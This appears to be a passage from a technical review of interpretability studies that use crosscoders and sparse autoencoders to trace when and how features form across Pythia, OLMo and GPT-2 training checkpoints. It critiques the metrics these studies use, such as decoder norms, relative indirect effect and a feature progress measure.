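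They tested this reading with linear probes. For each latent in a 6,144-latent crosscoder on Pythia-160M, they recorded the tokens on which it was active, then trained one probe per checkpoint to predict whether it was active from that checkpoint's activations alone, using 100 million tokens for each latent. The labels were the same at every checkpoint and only the activations differed. If the norm tracks strength, probe error should fall as the norm rises. The correlation between norm and probe error averaged −0.867 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

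This check is useful because a probe can use any direction and does not depend on the decoder vector. But it used only the smallest dictionary, and its labels came from the crosscoder itself, so it doesn't show whether a latent corresponds to a real concept. A correlation of this size could also come largely from the difference between checkpoints with the feature and checkpoints without it. The norm is therefore better suited to dating a feature's appearance than to showing that a feature has doubled in strength.

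### Features present at the start and features that appear near step 1,000

When Ge and colleagues plotted the norm curves of 50 randomly chosen latents, most followed one of two patterns. One is the pattern of initialization features, which are detectable in the random, untrained network. They can respond to particular tokens, such as "vocal", because even an untrained network gives every token its own random vector, and a trace of that vector reaches the later layers. Their norms drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then decay slowly. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M are initialization features. Most of the middle layers look like layer 6.

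Emergent features are absent at the start of training and begin to form mainly around step 1,000. Some peak soon afterwards, others much later, and a few appear only late in training. The decoder vectors of most features also change direction sharply around step 1,000. This timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

The relative size of the two groups depends partly on which checkpoints the dictionary is fitted to. Eleven of the 32 precede step 1,000, so a latent can lower the loss by helping to reconstruct a barely trained network. He et al. found that early-decaying features almost disappeared from their dictionary of output weights when they left out the checkpoints nearest initialization.

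Ge and colleagues also asked whether features emerge abruptly enough to account for the sudden changes that Elhage and colleagues suspected behind smooth loss curves. They measured how long each feature took to go from first appearance to peak. The times varied widely, with some features forming gradually and others abruptly, so abrupt emergence is at most part of the explanation. A feature that grew steadily over the 10,000 steps between late checkpoints could also appear to have emerged abruptly.

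To see whether features last, they defined a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Most emergent features had lifetimes above 60% of the checkpoints, and Ge and colleagues conclude that language models retain learned features robustly. Since the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, however, these lifetimes are not durations:

| Feature present from | Checkpoints | Share of the 32 checkpoints | Share of training steps |
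|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 to step 512 | 11 | 34% | 0.4% |
| Step 1,000 to step 9,000 | 9 | 28% | 6% |
| Step 47,000 to step 143,000 | 8 | 25% | 67% |
| Step 1,000 to step 143,000 | 21 | 66% | 99% |

A feature that emerges at step 47,000 and never fades has a lower lifetime score than one that is gone after the first 0.4% of the run. But for features that emerge at step 1,000, a lifetime above 60% is strong evidence of persistence, because it requires surviving at no fewer than 20 of the 21 checkpoints from that step onwards. A fairer measure would be the share of checkpoints after a feature's emergence at which it survives.

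A latent that helps at many checkpoints lowers the total reconstruction error more than one that helps at a few, so a dictionary of limited size probably favours long-lived features. But temporal splitting shortens the measured lifetimes by dividing one concept among several latents, though Ge and colleagues consider it rare.

### Simple features first, complex ones later

To test whether later features are more complex, Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate 100 randomly chosen emergent features. It scored each feature based on the ten passages where the feature was most active, on a scale from 1 (a single specific word or token) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The scores correlated with the step at which the features peaked (r = 0.309, p = 0.002).

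Peak time is correlated with the scores, but it accounts for only a little under 10% of their variation. With 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.12 and 0.48. The correlation is also with when features peak, which can be long after they first appear.

A second test sorted features by fixed rules instead of a rater's judgement. In the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder, Ge and colleagues searched for three types that earlier research had described:

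- A previous-token feature responds to whatever follows a certain token. In its top 20 passages, the preceding token had to be the same more than 80% of the time, while no single active token could account for 30% or more of the cases. They found 230.
- An induction feature helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B and later A again, the feature is active on the second A and helps predict B. It had to be inactive on the first occurrence. They found 827.
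- A context-sensitive feature stays active through long stretches of a particular kind of text. Its top 20 passages had to contain more than 4,000 active tokens, and it could be active on fewer than 2 million of 100 million tokens overall. They found 822.

Previous-token features arose early, at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction and context-sensitive features came later and over a wider range, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues see a progression from previous-token to induction to context-sensitive features. The first step is well supported and has a known mechanism. To continue the sequence "A B ... A" with B, a model has to find the earlier B, and it can do so only if the representation of B already records that A came before it. The order of the other two types is less clear because their ranges overlap so much. The three types together make up no more than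 6% of the dictionary.

The late date for induction features is surprising. According to He and colleagues, earlier work on large models found that induction heads, the attention components that copy repeated sequences, form suddenly at 1% to 2% of training. In Pythia that would be roughly steps 1,400 to 2,900. Both findings may be right if the ability appears early and the features that the rule picks out keep growing or specializing for a long time.

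### Tying features to grammar

A strong feature might still have no effect on what the model predicts. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each latent in the 98,304-latent crosscoder contributes to particular tasks. They wrote the layer-6 activation as the sum of the latents' contributions plus whatever the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and chose a number $m$ that measures success. For subject–verb agreement, $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Each sentence $x$ has a corrupted partner $\tilde{x}$, in which the singular and plural are swapped. The attribution of latent $i$ is

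$$\text{attr}_i = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

A latent's attribution multiplies the difference in its code between the two sentences by the effect of a small change in the code on the score difference $m$. Suppose a latent has a code of 2 on "The teachers near the desk" and 0 on "The teacher near the desk", and each unit of code raises $m$ by 0.15. Its attribution is 0.3. Because the effect can vary with the size of the code, Ge and colleagues averaged it over ten points between the two sentences.

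All checkpoints share the code, although the gate can switch it off at some of them. So when a latent's attribution changes during training, it is mostly because its decoder vector has changed or because later layers use it differently.

Ge and colleagues ran the analysis on 1,000 examples per task. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates subject and verb, two features for plural nouns became important first, one of them specialized for plural subjects. A feature that marks compound subjects and the phrases that follow a noun became important next, followed by two that mark where such a phrase ends, one more accurately than the other. These last three features took turns as the largest contributor. They interpret this as the model replacing parts of its mechanism while still performing the same task, but a dictionary that splits one concept among several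 latents could produce a similar pattern.

Attribution is an approximation, so they also intervened on the latents directly. They ranked the latents by average attribution over all checkpoints, then tested removing the top ones and, separately, keeping only the top ones. A few tens of latents were generally enough to ruin or restore performance, while randomly chosen latents had far less effect.

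The exception was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents badly damaged performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the latents that tell the two names apart are only part of what the task requires. They also acknowledge that all the tasks are simple, partly because Pythia is limited.

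### Other seeds, another model and another corpus

To test whether the pattern was specific to one training run, Ge and colleagues fitted 24,576-latent crosscoders to two more Pythia-160M models that started from different random weights. The initialization features followed the same curves as before, and emergent features again began to rise around step 1,000. The attribution experiment on agreement also worked on both models.

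Fitting the crosscoder on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, instead of SlimPajama produced nearly identical curves. Fitting it to every second checkpoint, 16 in all, also produced nearly identical curves, though with less detail over time.

A GPT-2 model from Stanford's Mistral project also had emergent features that rose around step 1,000, but its initialization features peaked later than Pythia's. Ge and colleagues trace the difference to GPT-2's position vectors, which it adds to the token vectors to mark each token's place in the text. At the start of training, the position vectors are larger than the token vectors and make up most of the activation's length, so the token features look weak after rescaling. A feature's decoder norm can thus change because of something else in the activation.

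BLOOM and OLMo lack the early checkpoints needed for the same test. The replications show that the pattern does not depend on the random seed or the fitting corpus. But they all use the same method on models of about the same size, so they leave open whether another method or a much larger model would give the same result.

### Does pretraining have two phases?

Pythia's loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few emergent features exist. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the loss of Pythia-160M was 11.0 at step 2, 8.2 at step 128, 5.4 at step 1,000 and 4.7 at step 2,000. Ge and colleagues propose that during this first drop the model learns coarse statistics of text in a "statistical learning phase", then turns to sparse features in a "feature learning phase" once there is little more to gain from those statistics.

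Their first evidence concerns n-grams, or sequences of *n* tokens. A unigram distribution gives each token's overall frequency, and a bigram distribution gives its frequency after a particular preceding token. Ge and colleagues estimated both from 10 million tokens of text and compared them with the model's predictions using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both divergences fell quickly to low values early in training, while the loss approached the entropy of the two distributions, which is the lowest loss a model could reach using only those frequencies.

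*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) supports the first half of this account. It finds that trained models encode overall token frequencies along a single direction. In every Pythia model tested, this encoding is absent at initialization and forms within a few thousand steps.

A low n-gram divergence shows that a model has learned the simple statistics by that checkpoint, but not that it has learned nothing else. A model that uses rich context and predicts well will also, on average, match the unigram and bigram frequencies of the text. The unigram and bigram curves aren't independent evidence. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the early fall in bigram divergence came mostly from learning unigram frequencies, because a model that has learned only those is already closer to the bigram distribution than an untrained one.

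Other work finds a longer sequence of stages. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, predictions first approached unigram frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and then moved away from both. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports the same progression through increasingly long n-grams in every model it tested, including 18 new ones of three architectures. It also finds that the models' predictions correlate with similarity of meaning after the first 10 to 100 steps, well before Ge and colleagues see most features form. Statistical learning also continues after step 1,000. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that Pythia-12B learned to adapt to artificial bigram text within a single passage only after step 8,000.

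There are also signs that the model had learned more than simple frequencies by step 1,000. *Reading Without a Reader* tested Pythia-160M on BLiMP, a benchmark in which a model should prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair. It scored 51% at step 128 (chance level), 65% at step 1,000 and 72% at step 2,000. Either local word statistics are enough to solve some of the pairs, or useful features had begun to form between steps 128 and 1,000.

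The second piece of evidence is total feature dimensionality, which adds up the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself. Ge and colleagues apply the toy-model formula to the decoder vectors at each checkpoint and divide the total by the number of dimensions in the activation. In both Pythia models, this fraction falls and then rises around the turning point. In Pythia-160M it ends at about 70%. Ge and colleagues infer that the model packs the initialization features closer together to make room for the emergent ones.

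The share falls and then rises in both models, but it reaches a lower level in Pythia-6.9B, which Ge and colleagues attribute to that model's relatively small dictionary. The measure uses the same decoder vectors as the norm curves, so it is not independent evidence for the date. It also leaves out any features the crosscoder missed, which was not a problem in the toy network, where every feature was known. The penalty discourages latents that are active on many tokens, so the crosscoder is poorly suited to representing a direction like the one for token frequency, which matters for every prediction. This could explain part of the apparent lack of new features before step 1,000.

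*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how many dimensions the activations of Pythia and OLMo effectively occupy, which requires no dictionary. The count of phases differed from the crosscoder's. There were three, starting with a warm-up, even though the loss fell almost steadily throughout.

The training schedule is another possible cause of the turning point. Pythia's learning rate rises during a warmup that, according to He and colleagues, ends at step 1,430, during the period when most features begin to form. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that Pythia's predictions change far more between saved checkpoints during warmup than afterwards, and that the changes settle into a narrow range after step 10,000. The extra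 Pythia seeds cannot show whether the schedule or the learning process is responsible, because they use the same training recipe. He and colleagues halved the warmup in a small model and the timing of its output weights stayed the same, but that experiment did not track features in the activations.

In the GPT-2 replication, each training step used less text than in Pythia, so by step 1,000 GPT-2 had seen only a quarter as much. If its features do begin to form at the same step as Pythia's, the number of weight updates may matter more than the amount of text. Training a set of small models with different warmups and batch sizes, and fitting a crosscoder to each, could test this directly.

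## Crosscoders fitted to two or three checkpoints to trace grammar

Ge and colleagues' crosscoders take a lot of compute to fit, and most of their latents are irrelevant to any given task. Bayazit and colleagues used less compute by choosing one skill, subject-verb agreement, and fitting small crosscoders to two or three checkpoints between which the model seemed to change. They estimated how much each latent contributes to that skill at each checkpoint. Their English results come from Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and they also used BLOOM to study features shared between languages.

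The English test sentences come from BLiMP. Each of the 3,577 examples stops just before the verb, where a single token determines whether the continuation is correct. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Two of the four sentence types test regular and irregular plurals. The other two put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer".

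### Choosing checkpoints where the model changes

Bayazit and colleagues looked for two signs of change, a jump in accuracy on the agreement sentences and a shift in the model's middle-layer activations. To measure the shift, they ran the same sentences through every pair of checkpoints and averaged the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. A run of checkpoints with similar activations suggests a stable period, and a sudden drop in similarity suggests a reorganisation.

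In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion. The curve had a smaller bend at 1 billion, because the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before it could handle a distracting clause. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 (the final step), and the token counts assume 2 million tokens per step, slightly under the true figure. The 1-billion and 4-billion checkpoints fall on either side of step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features begin to form in other Pythia models.

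OLMo-1B changed in smaller stages. Accuracy and activations shifted at 2 billion tokens and again at 4 billion, then settled near 33 billion. Accuracy hardly moved after that, but the activations kept changing until the end of the run at about 3 trillion tokens. The chosen checkpoints were at these four points.

Activation similarity can reveal changes that accuracy misses, but it would also fall if a model rotated all its features and kept every concept. A crosscoder can in principle distinguish such a rotation from a change in the concepts themselves.

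Bayazit and colleagues used basic crosscoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Each had 16,384 latents, eight per activation dimension, and read the output of layer 8 of 16. For each model, they fitted one crosscoder to each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and one to the last three checkpoints, using 400 million tokens of that model's training text.

### The indirect effect of a latent

To measure what a latent does for agreement, they first score the model's choice of verb after a prefix $x$:

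$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

A lower score is better. The indirect effect of latent $i$ is the change in this score when its code $z_i$ is set to zero:

$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid z_i = 0) - m(x)$$

Suppose the model gives the correct verb, "have", a probability of 0.6 and "has" a probability of 0.2, so that $m = \log(0.2/0.6) = -1.10$. Without a certain latent, both probabilities are 0.4 and $m = 0$. The latent's indirect effect is 1.10, which is positive because the latent raised the probability of "have" relative to "has".

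Setting a latent to zero is a reasonable way to ablate it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) argues that zeroing an ordinary neuron is unprincipled, but a sparse latent is nonzero only when it accounts for some departure from the average activation. The choice of ablation value affects which latents count as important. Ge and colleagues compared each sentence with a partner of the opposite grammatical number, so a latent equally active on both received a score of zero. Such a latent can still have a large effect under zero ablation, which may be one reason why detectors of commas and newlines appear among the top latents for agreement.

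Exact ablation requires running the model once for each latent. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) rejects that approach for a search over nearly 600,000 sparse features and uses gradients instead, whose cost does not grow with the number of features. Bayazit and colleagues do the same, with integrated gradients, a method that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had already applied to agreement in finished models:

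$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = -z_i \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\alpha z}, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9$$

This works like the attribution of Ge and colleagues, except that the ten points lie between an empty code and the full code $z$. The method scales all the latents together, so ten passes are enough for the whole dictionary. It averages the estimates over the test sentences and sets any average below 0.1 to zero.

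### The Relative Indirect Effect

The Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE, expresses a latent's effect at each checkpoint as a share of its total effect. For two checkpoints $A$ and $B$ it is a single number, and for three it is a list:

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{B}|}{|\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{A}| + |\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{B}|}, \qquad \text{RelIE}_i = \frac{\big(|\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{A}|,\ |\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{B}|,\ |\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{C}|\big)}{|\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{A}| + |\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{B}| + |\widehat{\text{IE}}_i^{C}|}$$

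As a made-up example, suppose a latent has effects of 0.12 at 1 billion tokens, 0.48 at 4 billion and 0.60 at the end of the run. Dividing each effect by their sum, 1.20, gives a RelIE of (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). The latent contributed little at 1 billion tokens and became useful by 4 billion. For a pair of checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues assign a latent to the earlier one if its RelIE is below 0.3, to the later one if it is above 0.7, and to both otherwise.

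The formula has the same form as the relative decoder norm but uses effects instead of decoder vector lengths. They prefer it because the norm compares every latent and doesn't indicate which ones matter for a task. A latent can have a long decoder vector at some checkpoint and still not affect the model's choice of verb.

They tested this preference by exact ablation. For each sentence type, they took the ten latents with the largest indirect effects, removed them one at a time at both checkpoints of a pair, and calculated, as a ratio, how much more each removal changed the score at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one. They then checked how closely the rankings by RelIE and by relative decoder norm matched the ranking by this ratio. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for the norm in Pythia-1B, and 0.952 and 0.843 in OLMo-1B. The gap was widest for Pythia's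 earliest pair (0.957 against 0.710), but for OLMo's 4-billion and 33-billion pair the norm did slightly better, at 0.941 against 0.915.

RelIE has an advantage in this test because it estimates almost the same quantity that the ablations measure. The result is good evidence that the gradient estimates rank latents much as exact ablation would, at least for the ten strongest latents. It is weaker evidence against the norm, which did fairly well for a task-independent measure.

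### How well the small crosscoders fit

A sparse dictionary might fit barely trained networks poorly, since earlier work had found that sparse autoencoders do poorly on random networks. Bayazit and colleagues therefore checked the fit at each checkpoint by replacing the model's middle-layer output with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measuring how much the loss rose. They also counted dead latents, meaning those that were never active on the validation text.

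| Checkpoints (tokens) | Latents active per token | Dead latents | Rise in loss at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 128M, 1B | 88 | 9 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Pythia 1B, 4B | 214 | 1 | 0.05, 0.18 |
| Pythia 4B, 286B | 190 | 9 | 0.15, 0.48 |
| Pythia 1B, 4B, 286B | 215 | 19 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo 2B, 4B | 184 | 0 | 0.08, 0.20 |
| OLMo 4B, 33B | 227 | 0 | 0.14, 0.21 |
| OLMo 33B, 3T | 182 | 425 | 0.16, 0.35 |
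| OLMo 4B, 33B, 3T | 225 | 101 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |

Crosscoders fitted to early checkpoints had hardly any dead latents. The crosscoder with the most, 425 of 16,384, was fitted to the two OLMo checkpoints furthest apart in training. The small rises in loss at early checkpoints are weak evidence of good reconstruction, because a poor reconstruction adds little to the loss of a model that already predicts badly.

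The fit is worst at the end of training. A rise of 0.54 in Pythia's final loss means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about 58% of its previous value. The dictionary therefore misses much of what the finished model uses, and the latents it assigns to the last checkpoint are an incomplete sample of the model's late features.

### From word endings to kinds of noun

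The researchers hand-labelled the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint after reading the passages where each was most active. Using questions adapted from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they described each latent and judged how coherent its examples were and how complex its behaviour was. The annotators did not see the RelIE values, so knowing when a latent mattered couldn't have influenced their description of it.

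In the crosscoder for 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the latents specific to the earlier checkpoint include one for words ending in "-ese" and one for names ending in "-ara". Those specific to 1 billion tokens include detectors of "-ists", "-ans" and the singular noun "woman". Both checkpoints share latents for the irregular plurals "people" and "men". Broader classes appear in the crosscoder fitted to the last three checkpoints, as these six latents illustrate:

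| Latent responds to | Share at 1B | Share at 4B | Share at 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

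Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical classes. These examples fit that account, as does the progression from simple to complex features that Ge and colleagues found by other means. But of the nine top latents specific to the end of Pythia's run, only three respond to grammatical classes. Three others respond to names, two respond to newlines, and one has no clear description. OLMo also departs from Pythia's order. Its latent for nouns formed from verbs and similar nouns has all its effect at 4 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint in its triplet.

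The model may not have learned the very early detectors. Ge and colleagues found that many single-token features exist before training. Bayazit and colleagues didn't fit a crosscoder to step 0, so their results can't show whether the "-ese" latent at step 64 formed during training or came from the random starting weights.

### New latents after accuracy levels off

Pythia's accuracy on agreement changes little between 4 billion tokens and the end of the run. Among the 100 latents with the largest effects, those shared by these two checkpoints are the most important, as expected for two models that perform equally well. But many others have nearly all their effect at only one checkpoint. OLMo likewise has top latents specific to its 3-trillion-token checkpoint, long after its accuracy has leveled off, including one for plural countable objects and several for newlines. Bayazit and colleagues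 infer that the model's concepts keep developing after its accuracy stops improving.

However, accuracy measures only whether the correct verb is more likely than the wrong one, whereas the indirect effect measures by how much. If a model goes from giving the correct verb 60% and the wrong one 40% to giving them 95% and 5%, its accuracy stays the same, but it could well use additional latents to widen the gap. New latents after the plateau may therefore reflect continued improvement at the same skill instead of a change in method.

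The results also don't date these latents closely. Pythia's 4-billion-token checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through training, and the next checkpoint in the study is the final one. A latent specific to that last checkpoint could have formed at 5 billion tokens or at 280 billion. He et al. used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 18 of which fall between these two.

### Two latents for one concept

The L1 penalty can also make a latent look exclusive to one model when it is not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, fitted a crosscoder of this type to Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Most of the latents that it marked as exclusive to the chat model were not specific to that model. The penalty can shrink a latent's decoder vector to zero in a model where the concept is present but weaker. The crosscoder can also split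 the concept between latents, as in the French example.

These errors made the decoder norm a poor guide to importance. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 supposedly exclusive latents by relative norm and added their contributions to the original model's activations. The top half brought the predictions no closer to the chat model's than the bottom half did. They then fitted a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch and has no penalty on decoder norms. There, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a reply, and the bottom half closed 6%.

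This is a reason to prefer RelIE to the norm, but RelIE has the same weakness. A latent affects the model at a checkpoint only through its decoder vector for that checkpoint. If the penalty has wrongly shrunk that vector to zero, removing the latent changes nothing, so its indirect effect is also zero.

Some published labels look like cases of this. In OLMo's three-checkpoint crosscoder, one latent for regular plural nouns has an effect only at the 4-billion-token checkpoint, and another with the same description has an effect only at the 33-billion-token checkpoint. The model may have replaced one representation with another, or the crosscoder may have split a single concept in two.

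The Pythia crosscoders also give conflicting results. In the crosscoder fitted to the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, a latent for plural nouns that denote groups of people has a RelIE of 0.00, meaning that it matters only at 1 billion. In the three-checkpoint crosscoder, a similar latent for "students" and "bloggers" has 2% of its effect at 1 billion. The first result would mean that the concept formed before 1 billion tokens, and the second that it formed after. The two latents may represent different things despite their similar descriptions. Comparing the tokens on which each is active would show how much they overlap.

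### What a ratio leaves out

RelIE does not show how large a latent's effects are. The latent in the earlier example, with effects of 0.12, 0.48 and 0.60, has the same RelIE as one with effects ten times larger. This matters most at the earliest checkpoints. At 128 million tokens Pythia does no better than chance at choosing verbs, so a latent specific to that checkpoint may not help with the task.

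The absolute values also discard the sign. If the example latent had an effect of −0.48 at 4 billion tokens, it would push the model away from the correct verb there, but its RelIE would still be (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). The cut-off at 0.1 can also exaggerate differences. If it applies before the division, a latent with effects of 0.11 and 0.09 at two checkpoints counts as belonging entirely to the first. Reporting the signed effects next to the ratio would deal with all three problems.

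### Few checkpoints or many

The small crosscoders need much less compute. One for three checkpoints has about 200 million weights, a fifth as many as Pythia-1B, and takes about 12 hours to fit on a single A100 graphics processor. Focusing on one task also reduces the dictionary to a few dozen latents, which people can read and label by hand.

The choice of checkpoints determines what the method can find. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that a different selection could change the conclusions, and that their agreement sentences don't reflect the variety of real language. They chose the checkpoints using behaviour on the same task they then explained, so features unrelated to agreement could influence the choice only through the activations on those sentences. The method also can't detect a feature that rises and falls between two checkpoints, and they used only three, whereas Ge and colleagues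 used 32.

RelIE's definition allows more than three checkpoints. Ge and colleagues already estimated how much their latents contribute to agreement throughout training, so RelIE could be calculated from a dictionary like theirs. The results would show when, within Pythia's long final interval, the late grammatical latents became useful.

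## Sparse autoencoders passed on from checkpoint to checkpoint

A crosscoder has to hold the activations of all its checkpoints at once, so its size grows with the number of checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with SAE-Track, a method that fits an ordinary sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint in turn, starting from the trained weights of the previous one. The paper's main results come from the activations entering layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

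### How a latent keeps its number

The researchers train the first autoencoder from random weights to reconstruct the activations of the untrained network. They copy its weights into a second autoencoder, train that one on the next checkpoint's activations, and repeat this until the last checkpoint. Each latent therefore begins a round with the encoder and decoder vectors it had at the end of the previous round, which is known as a warm start. If the activations have changed only a little between checkpoints, the latent needs only a small adjustment and keeps responding to the same text.

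Starting each autoencoder from the previous one also saves a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues used 300 million tokens for the first autoencoder, 5 million for each of the next four and 15 million for each one after that. Over the roughly 57 checkpoints in their schedule for Pythia-410M, this works out to about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every autoencoder had used 300 million. Each round needs only the current checkpoint and the previous dictionary, so the autoencoders can be trained while the language model is still training. A crosscoder for the whole run can't be trained until the last checkpoint is available.

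### How far apart the checkpoints are

Xu and colleagues justify the warm start with a theorem about how much an activation can change in one training step. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the activation of a given token at step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The theorem assumes that the gradient is never longer than some number $G$. It also assumes that the activation never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the weights. Then

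$$\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

which is smaller than any chosen $\epsilon$ if $\eta < \epsilon/(LG)$. The proof is short. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, which is at most $\eta G$, and the activation moves by at most $L$ times that distance.

The chain, however, skips most individual steps. Changes can add up over $K$ steps, so the bound becomes $K\eta LG$. Suppose activations have length 1 and one step can move them by at most 0.01. Two activations of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound rules out nothing once the gap between checkpoints reaches 200 steps. Xu and colleagues used every Pythia checkpoint up to step 23,000 and then every fifth one, which leaves gaps of 5,000 steps for most of the run. Only the first two gaps, from step 0 to 1 and from step 1 to 2, consist of a single step. At that point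 the learning rate is still close to zero and the model hardly changes.

The bound is a worst case, and activations may move far less than it allows because successive updates partly cancel. But the evidence for smooth change is weakest around step 1,000, when most features begin to form and Pythia has few checkpoints. The later autoencoders' fast training is indirect evidence of continuity, since a warm start would save little training if the activations had changed completely.

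Xu and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for the method and accept that real training may depart from its assumptions. They also list the lack of closely spaced checkpoints among the reasons why a latent can't always be tracked. The GPT-2 models from Stanford's Mistral project have more closely spaced checkpoints, one every 50 steps from step 100 to 2,000 and every 100 steps from there to 20,000. Researchers can measure the change in a token's activation between two saved checkpoints directly, without relying on the theorem.

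### Tokens, concepts and three phases

Xu and colleagues read the passages on which each latent was most active at successive checkpoints to see what it represented. They call a latent token-level if it responds mainly to one token, such as "century", and concept-level if it responds to different tokens with a related meaning. For example, "authentication" and "getRole()" both activate a latent for user authentication. Weak concept-level latents fall between the two and respond to forms of one word, such as "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing".

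They divide the run into three phases. The first, initialization and warmup, has token-level latents and a lot of noise. In the emergent phase, concept-level latents begin to form and the noise decreases. Their examples of this phase come from steps 5,000 to 11,000. In the convergent phase, both kinds of latents stabilize. The token-level latents in the first phase match the initialization features that Ge and colleagues found.

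A latent's index also makes it possible to compare its meaning at the beginning and the end. Xu and colleagues sorted 256 randomly sampled latents into three patterns:

| Pattern | At the first checkpoint | At the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | One token | The same token |
| Shifting | One token | Another token, or a concept |
| Grouping | No clear meaning | One token, or a concept |

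Xu and colleagues describe this as a complete set, but it doesn't include features that disappear. If the feature an inherited latent represented is gone by the next checkpoint, training the autoencoder there will probably make the latent represent something else or leave it inactive. The first outcome looks like shifting, and the second is missing from the analysis because Xu and colleagues exclude latents that are never or hardly ever active. A latent may shift because the model changed what one direction represents, or only because the autoencoder reassigned the latent to another feature. They concede that the method can't follow every initial feature, and describe it as a tool for studying feature dynamics that does not enforce strict consistency.

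The labels are also subjective, since people assigned them by hand, and they are based only on the strongest examples. For example, at step 0 the top passages for one latent for the token "firm" mix "issued a firm threat" with "oil firm for decades". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000 most of them concern companies, and by the end all of them do. Xu and colleagues conclude that such latents narrow to a word's most prominent meaning as the model learns to tell meanings apart. But the latent may still respond weakly to the adjective, and those weak responses wouldn't appear in a list of top passages.

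### Measuring how far a feature has formed

The progress measure replaces these judgements with a number. For each latent, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens, in their contexts, that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then go back to each earlier checkpoint and check how similar the model's activations on those 25 tokens are to one another:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_i^{t}\big) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_{\text{random}}\big)$$

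Here $A_i^t$ is the set of 25 activations at step $t$, and $\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all 300 pairs. The second term is the same average for randomly chosen tokens.

As a made-up example, suppose three tokens have pairwise similarities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 at an early checkpoint, and random tokens average 0.20. Then $M = 0.25 - 0.20 = 0.05$, so the three tokens are hardly more alike than random ones. If their similarities later rise to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 while the random average falls to 0.15, then $M = 0.65 - 0.15 = 0.50$. Three occurrences of "century" might already have an average similarity of 0.90 at the early checkpoint, which would give $M = 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$.

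The subtraction is important because activations often share a large common component, which makes unrelated tokens look alike. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped the activations at layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.36 between the cluster centres. Subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002.

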